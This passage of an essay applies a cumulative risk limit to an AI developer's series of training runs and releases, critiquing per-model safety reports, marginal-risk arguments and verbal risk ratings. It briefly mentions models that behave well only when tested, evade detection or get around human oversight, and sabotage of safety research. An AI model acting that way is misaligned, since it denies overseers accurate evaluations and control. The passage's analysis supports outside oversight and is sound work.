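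In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar also gives a reason to be wary of plans. Decision theorists often say that maximising expected value pays off in the long run. Lazar replies that defenders of constraints can't justify a choice now by its long-run results, since they think the ends don't always justify the means. The plan method does consider long-run results, but it uses them to rule plans out, so a programme's distant benefits never excuse a total risk that is over the limit.

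### Which release is the wrong one?

Suppose the developer makes eleven releases and nothing goes wrong. The total risk was 1.0945%, so the series broke the limit. One might then ask which release was wrong. The eleventh was no more dangerous than the first, and if the developer had skipped the fourth, the total would have stayed within the limit even after the eleventh.

Tenenbaum can say that the series was wrong even though no single release was. This is convincing for the lift operator, because nobody can say exactly how many rides are too many. But the developer's limit is exact, and a different example from Tenenbaum and Raffman fits it better. Someone who wants to buy milk on the way home passes seven shops. He can skip any one of them, but if he skips the first six, he has to stop at the seventh. Similarly, the developer can choose which ten models to release, but once it has released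 ten, it has to hold back the next. The eleventh release is wrong because by then no permissible plan includes it.

If the developer intended from the start to make fifty releases, it did something wrong sooner. Suppose it adopts that plan and goes bankrupt after three releases. It has imposed a risk of 0.3%, which would have been permissible as part of a smaller programme. But on Tenenbaum's view, committing itself to the fifty was a further act, and a wrongful one. When a company adopts a plan, it usually signs contracts and hires staff, which makes the later releases more likely. So adopting the plan can add to the risk, even if an intention by itself endangers nobody.

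### Counting the risks already taken

After ten safe releases, the developer may want to disregard them. Given that they were safe, the chance that one more causes a catastrophe is 0.1%, and 1.0945% is no longer the probability of anything that could still happen.

But a developer that forgets each safe release can still make all fifty, just as it could if it restored its allowance every time. A policy that allows an eleventh release after ten safe ones carries a risk of 1.0945%. We have to judge a policy by the risk it carried before the results came in, because adopting it meant accepting that things might go badly.

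A variant of the self-torturer supports this. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac who receives all the same offers but forgets each one and has no reason to expect another. He believes his pain comes from an accidental injury. He seems reasonable every time he takes the money, even though he ends up in agony, while the ordinary self-torturer who does the same seems irrational. The two face identical choices at each step and differ only in what they know about the rest of the series. The developer's earlier releases matter in the same way, because they show which policy it is following.

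Some past risks also aren't over yet. A person who has smoked for years may already have a cancer that nobody has found, and a model that has done no harm so far may still be in use. If half the risk of each release comes after its first year (an invented figure), ten releases that are each a year old still carry a combined risk of about 0.5%. Even an agent that counted only future risks would have to add this to the risk of the next release.

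The hardest case for counting the total risk is an emergency that nobody foresaw. After the tenth release, an epidemic might break out that an eleventh model could help to stop. A developer that wants to be able to respond can plan seven releases and keep enough of its allowance in reserve for three more. If it waits until the allowance has run out and then decides that its situation is exceptional, it will be relying on its own judgement when it has the most to gain from misjudging the situation.

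### An agent that won't stop as planned

A plan for ten releases is within the limit only if the developer stops at ten. In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a new book. The best thing he could do is accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, whereas if he declines, the editor will find someone less expert who will write it.

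Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline, because what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later. Philosophers call this view actualism. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, because he can accept and write the review, and only his laziness stops him.

For a risk limit, the actualist view is the safer one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer will break its plan to stop after ten releases and go on to fifty (an invented figure, like the others here). The total risk of starting is then 0.6 × 0.9955% + 0.4 × 4.88%, or about 2.5%. If the developer knows this, it can't say it is following a plan with a risk of 0.9955%.

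An unreliable agent can still start if it plans to stop early enough to allow for the chance that it won't stop. If the developer plans to stop after nine releases, the total risk stays within 1% as long as the chance of running on to fifty is no more than 2.6%. If it plans to stop after five, that chance can be as high as about 11%. The developer can also make itself more reliable, for example by giving someone outside the company the power to block the sixth release.

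But actualism can also be too lenient on a badly behaved agent. Suppose the developer says it should release a model with a 2% risk now, because otherwise it will give in to its investors next year and release one with a 5% risk. If we compare only what would actually happen, releasing now looks safer. Yet the developer could refuse both releases, and it would be citing its own future wrongdoing as a reason to do wrong today.

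The best reply is to count an agent's expected failures against its plans but never in their favour. This asymmetry is justified because the constraint exists to protect other people from the agent. They need more protection from an unreliable agent, so its unreliability should not leave them with less. Many defenders of constraints already accept a similar view, that a man who has planted a bomb may not kill a bystander to reduce the total number of people he kills.

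### Deciding one step at a time

The method also applies to agents who make one decision, see how it goes, and then make another. A plan here means any set of acts that the agent could adopt, so a developer without a release schedule can still ask how many releases it will make if it carries on as it is. It has an excuse only if it couldn't have foreseen the series, as the amnesiac couldn't. A company that failed to keep records of its earlier releases wouldn't have that excuse.

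It is less clear whether such an agent needs a plan. Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should decide in advance where to stop, say at setting 25, and stick to that decision. If she goes past that point, she has little reason to expect she will stop anywhere else, and she can foresee that she will regret going on.

Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree. If the self-torturer plans to stop at 25 and actually stops at 26, she has more money and no noticeable pain, so it is hard to see what was irrational about going on. People also often stop in time without any plan. Someone who takes a break from writing an urgent memo to browse the internet doesn't usually decide exactly when to go back to work, but she goes back while she can still finish the memo. White (2017) considers both approaches and finds each incomplete.

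Tenenbaum and Raffman's first point also holds for the developer. If the developer planned seven releases and makes eight, it has departed from its plan but has not broken a limit that would have allowed ten.

They are less convincing on the second point when it comes to risk. The person browsing the internet can look at the clock, and the self-torturer will notice if she is in much more pain than she was a hundred settings ago. The developer gets no such signal, because ten safe releases feel just like five, and if anything, each one makes the next feel safer. Its competitors will also give it the same reasons to make the eleventh release as the tenth. Bratman's worry that an agent who passes one stopping point will pass them all is therefore more realistic for a developer than for the self-torturer. A developer that won't commit to a plan should at least keep a running total of the risks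 it has taken and check it before each release.

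## Applying the test to AI training runs and model releases

Suppose the imagined developer plans to release a model every month for three years. Each release carries a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and the developer's limit is 1%. Both figures are again invented. The table shows how the verdict changes with the unit of assessment and how the releases are connected.

| Unit of assessment | How the risk behaves | Total risk | Within the limit? |
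|---|---|---|---|
| One release | Any of the ways below | 0.1% | Yes |
| Half a year (6 releases) | Separate risk each time | 0.6% | Yes |
| One year (12 releases) | Separate risk each time | 1.19% | No |
| Three-year plan (36 releases) | Separate risk each time | 3.54% | No |
| Three-year plan | Half from a shared flaw that would show at once, half separate | 1.83% | No |
| Three-year plan | Shared flaw that shows 1 time in 10 | 0.98% | Yes |
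| Three-year plan | Shared flaw, certain to show at the first release | 0.1% | Yes |

The developer has planned all 36 releases, and they endanger the same people every time, so the limit applies to the plan's total risk, even though the monthly schedule isn't artificial splitting. An allowance of 1% a year would let the developer make ten releases each year, for a total risk of about 3% over the three years.

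If the risks are separate, the developer could stop after the tenth release. It could also release a model every four months, which gives nine releases and a total risk of 0.9%, or keep the monthly schedule and cut the risk of each release to about 0.028%.

The slower schedule helps only if the danger comes from the act of releasing a model. If 0.1% is instead the risk of leaving the strongest model in use for another month, the developer takes that risk whether or not it releases a new model, and could lower it only by restricting or withdrawing the current one. If the danger comes from new abilities, a release that combines four months of progress may carry four months' worth of risk.

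### Finding out whether the risk is shared

Over three years, separate risks add up to about 35 times the risk from a shared flaw that would have appeared at the first release. The developer would prefer its risk to come from a shared flaw, so it should have to provide evidence that it does.

A shared flaw has to come from something the models have in common, such as a training method or a safety filter. If a fault found in one model turns up in others trained the same way, that suggests a common source. But even models from one company may be too different to assess together. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act against its developer's intentions. It also applied the report to the later Claude Opus 4.1, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which didn't meet its conditions.

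Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, also draws on similarity between models. Claude Opus 4.6 differed only moderately from Claude Opus 4.5, which many people had already used. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behave well only when tested, Opus 4.5 should have behaved differently in use, and Anthropic saw no such change. The company took this as some reassurance about Opus 4.6 but acknowledged that it didn't by itself rule out models that consistently evade detection.

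This reasoning covers only dangers that the earlier model could have revealed. A flaw that all the models share might do no harm until one is capable enough to cause damage with it. In that case, the risk would rise with each release instead of disappearing after the first.

Misuse looks more like a separate risk with each release. Each new model gives attackers new abilities and often has new safeguards, so a failed attempt to build a weapon with one model is only weak evidence that an attempt with the next will fail too.

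Near misses can help here because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose there are a hundred serious near misses for every catastrophe (an invented ratio). If each release carried a separate 0.1% risk of catastrophe, about one release in ten would produce a near miss, and the chance of no near misses in all 36 releases would be only 2%. Three years without one would therefore be good evidence against a separate risk that high, provided the developer would have noticed any near misses. Unrelated near misses that kept occurring would be evidence for such a risk.

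Most developers probably face both kinds of risk. In the half-and-half case, the first year's releases carry a total risk of 0.65%, and the plan goes over the limit at the twentieth release.

### What developers and lawmakers assess

Assessments usually cover a single model. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each model it releases, reporting tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Some researchers also want developers to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The imagined developer could write a sound safety case for each of its 36 models without ever having to argue that all 36 together are acceptable.

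OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company assesses risk under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. The process applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and sometimes to models used internally, when the risk is that they might get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

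California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. It defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could contribute to in a single incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise calls for a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. A developer could complete these reports for every model without anyone adding up the risks across models.

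Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to assessing a developer's total risk. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each covers all models in public use on a chosen date and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already reported on. The February report assessed "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including older models still in use. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports go further than system cards because they assess overall risk.

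But adding up risks across models on one date doesn't add them up over time. If the imagined developer published a report every six months, it could truthfully state each time that the risk of the latest six releases was 0.6%, which is within the limit. After six such reports, the total risk would be 3.54%. The sequencing objection therefore applies to a series of reports as well as to a series of releases.

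Anthropic's policy requires each report to review changes in the company's safeguards and explain how it will keep monitoring the risks, but it doesn't require a running total of risk or a forecast for planned models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that the August 2026 report covers misalignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts in ways its developers would reject) only from present models. He would have liked it to estimate the risk from future models too.

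### Comparing each model with the last one

Developers have good reasons to compare a new model with its predecessor. Months of real use reveal things that a few weeks of testing can't, and repeating every test on a model that has barely changed is wasteful. Judging which of two models is riskier is also often easier than estimating the risk of either one. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, though it has to justify each grouping.

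A model that is "no riskier than the last model" still adds risk, though the phrase suggests otherwise. If every model in the three-year plan is as dangerous as the first, each comparison shows no increase, but the total risk rises to 3.54%.

Small increases in risk from one release to the next make this worse. Suppose the developer accepts any model that is at most a fifth more dangerous than the one before and stays under the 1% limit. The first release carries a 0.1% risk, and each later one raises the risk by the full fifth. Every release follows both rules, but the twelfth carries a risk of 0.74%, more than seven times the first, and the year's total is 3.9%.

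Anthropic's policy calls for an extra analysis between Risk Reports when the company releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This guards against a series of small capability increases better than a comparison with the last release would, because several unanalysed increases could add up to a significant one. But an analysis in a system card counts as public analysis, so the baseline can rise with every card.

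A fixed baseline avoids the problem because ten small improvements count in full against it. The same policy contains two such baselines. One is for the threshold on models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To decide whether a team would otherwise need those experts, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The other is for the threshold on AI that speeds up AI research, where the company compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI.

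Any comparison also requires tests that can detect a difference. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an internal model, Model 2, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. If two models get full marks, the developer can't conclude that they are equally dangerous.

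### Comparing a developer with its rivals

Developers also measure how much risk they add to what competitors would impose anyway, which Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It gave up that promise in 2026 because it thought that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

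This may be right as a claim about consequences, but it doesn't show that an agent-relative constraint has been met. Looking only at marginal risk can also hide a danger. Suppose five companies each offer a model that would give a terrorist a 2% chance of building a working weapon, and using more than one wouldn't improve his chances. If any one company withdrew its model, he would use another, so all five could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though he still has a 2% chance of building the weapon.

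Anthropic's February report addresses this case with a second, "absolute" assessment of the risk the industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, that risk is 2%. The current policy also requires the company to explain its reasoning about competitors if it relies on marginal risk when the industry's risk is high. If that reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

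Under the policy, Anthropic drops the appeal to rivals only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed. That commitment ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, whereas a constraint would apply with or without the lead.

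### Why ratings in words don't add up

Anthropic (2026) has described its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The summary of the February report contains four ratings in words and no combined figure:

- The risk of sabotage by AI models was "very low but not negligible".
- The risk from automated research was "very low".
- The risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible".
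- The risk from new kinds was "low", with substantial uncertainty.

The summary gives no numerical ranges for its ratings. If, for illustration, "very low" means 0.01% to 0.5% and "low" means 0.5% to 2%, the combined risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.5%, so we couldn't tell whether it exceeds a limit of 1%. The summary also gives no period for the ratings, and a risk of 0.5% a year is about ten times as large as 0.5% a decade.

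The categories also overlap. Anthropic worries about sabotage partly because it could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance if a model distorted safety research. Anyone adding up the four risks would have to avoid counting the same disaster twice.

Ratings given at different times are even harder to combine. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The outside reviewer was METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage but called the risk "low".

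Anthropic later rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, so the risk had risen within the same category. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". In the card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it described the risk as "low rather than very low" and presented this as a change. A reader of all these documents can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold, or whether the earlier "low" was only a looser way of writing "very low".

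Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty can reasonably raise a rating. Suppose the imagined developer's best guess is 0.1% per release, but it thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true figure is 2%. Its overall estimate for one release should be 0.29%, nearly three times the best guess. For a year of twelve releases, the total is 3.2% instead of 1.19%. A report that gives only the best guess would leave out most of the estimated risk.

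### Risks that a count of releases leaves out

Several incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, including those in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), happened during training or testing, so developers take risks before release too. Suppose each of the imagined developer's models also needs a training run and a round of testing, each with a 0.05% risk. The risk per model doubles to about 0.2%, and the yearly total rises to 2.4%.

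Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally, so a total based on releases would count its risk as zero. Yet a model doing research inside an AI company could affect how its successors turn out. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Keeping a model in-house does reduce outsiders' opportunities to misuse it, so internal and public deployment need separate estimates.

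Exceptions to a safeguard can add up too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in filtering that lasted eleven months. If each of the 133 million exchanges had a 1 in 100 billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 0.13%, more than the imagined developer's risk for a whole release. Someone has to assess the practice as a whole, because no one would think to assess a single exchange.

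### Releases that lower later risk

Some releases make people safer, but a simple count would treat every release as a step towards the limit. Suppose a developer has reached its limit and then finds a fault in a model already in use. Leaving the model as it is would add 0.3% to the total risk over the next year, while releasing a corrected version would add 0.1%. If the developer can't withdraw the old model, it should release the corrected one despite having reached the limit, because doing so adds less risk.

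A release might also make the developer's own later releases safer. Suppose the first model of the year carries the usual 0.1% risk but is so good at finding flaws that it halves the risk of each of the other eleven. The year's total falls from 1.19% to 0.65%, which is within the limit. The developer may count this reduction because it lowers the total risk of the plan the developer is following.

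Still, the developer might be able to get the benefit without releasing the model, by using it internally to test the others. That would probably expose fewer people to misuse. The developer should also compare the plan with one that includes fewer releases. If it releases nothing else that year, there is no harm from later releases for the first model to prevent.

The hardest claim to judge is that a release reduces the danger from other developers. Anthropic argues that staying among the leading AI companies lets it develop safety methods, make them cheap enough for rivals to adopt, and inform governments about AI with the credibility of a company that builds it. In February, it judged that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", given that it considered the current risks low. It expected to rely more on these benefits to justify its work if the risks rose. But under a limit on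 total risk, the benefits would no longer count once the total exceeded the limit.

The reply is stronger if the release lowers everyone's overall risk. Suppose a release carries a 0.1% risk of killing everyone but lowers the risk from other developers by 0.3 percentage points. Everyone's risk then falls by 0.2 percentage points. The developer protects the same people it puts at risk, so it is hard to see who would have reason to object. Many defenders of constraints would still object, as they do to Kamm's ambulance that runs over pedestrians, but the case for an exception seems stronger when nobody is singled out and everyone's chances improve.

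In practice, the 0.3% would be very hard to establish. A new model can spread safety methods, but it can also push competitors to move faster. Anthropic lists such acceleration as a hard-to-analyse caveat to its low ratings. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make the same argument. A developer that wants credit for reducing risk elsewhere should therefore estimate that effect separately and report its own total without it.

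### Questions to put to a developer

1. How many models do you expect to train, use internally and release over the next three years, and what is the total risk? If the plan isn't fixed, assume that the current pace continues.

2. What range of probabilities does each of your ratings stand for, and over what period? Ask for the range even if it is wide, since "between 0.05% and 2% a year" can be compared with a limit and "low" can't.

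3. Which risks do your models share? For each one, ask how likely it is that the flaw would have appeared by now, and whether it could become dangerous only in a more capable model.

4. How does this model compare with the ones you offered three years ago? If the company has changed its tests or thresholds since then, it should assess an old model by the new standard. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

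5. Would you release this model if you had no competitors? If the answer is no, the developer is relying on marginal risk and should state the absolute risk too.

6. Which risky activities does your total leave out? Training runs, tests with the safeguards switched off, models that only employees use, and exceptions for contractors are the likeliest omissions.

7. Which of your releases are supposed to lower risk, and could you get the same result without releasing the model? The developer should be able to name the danger that would shrink and describe what it would expect to see if it were wrong.

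8. What have you already used of your allowance? Ask whether the count starts again from zero with each report or after each safe year.

9. At what total would you stop, and who outside the company could make you? Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and both work for the company whose releases they would have to stop.
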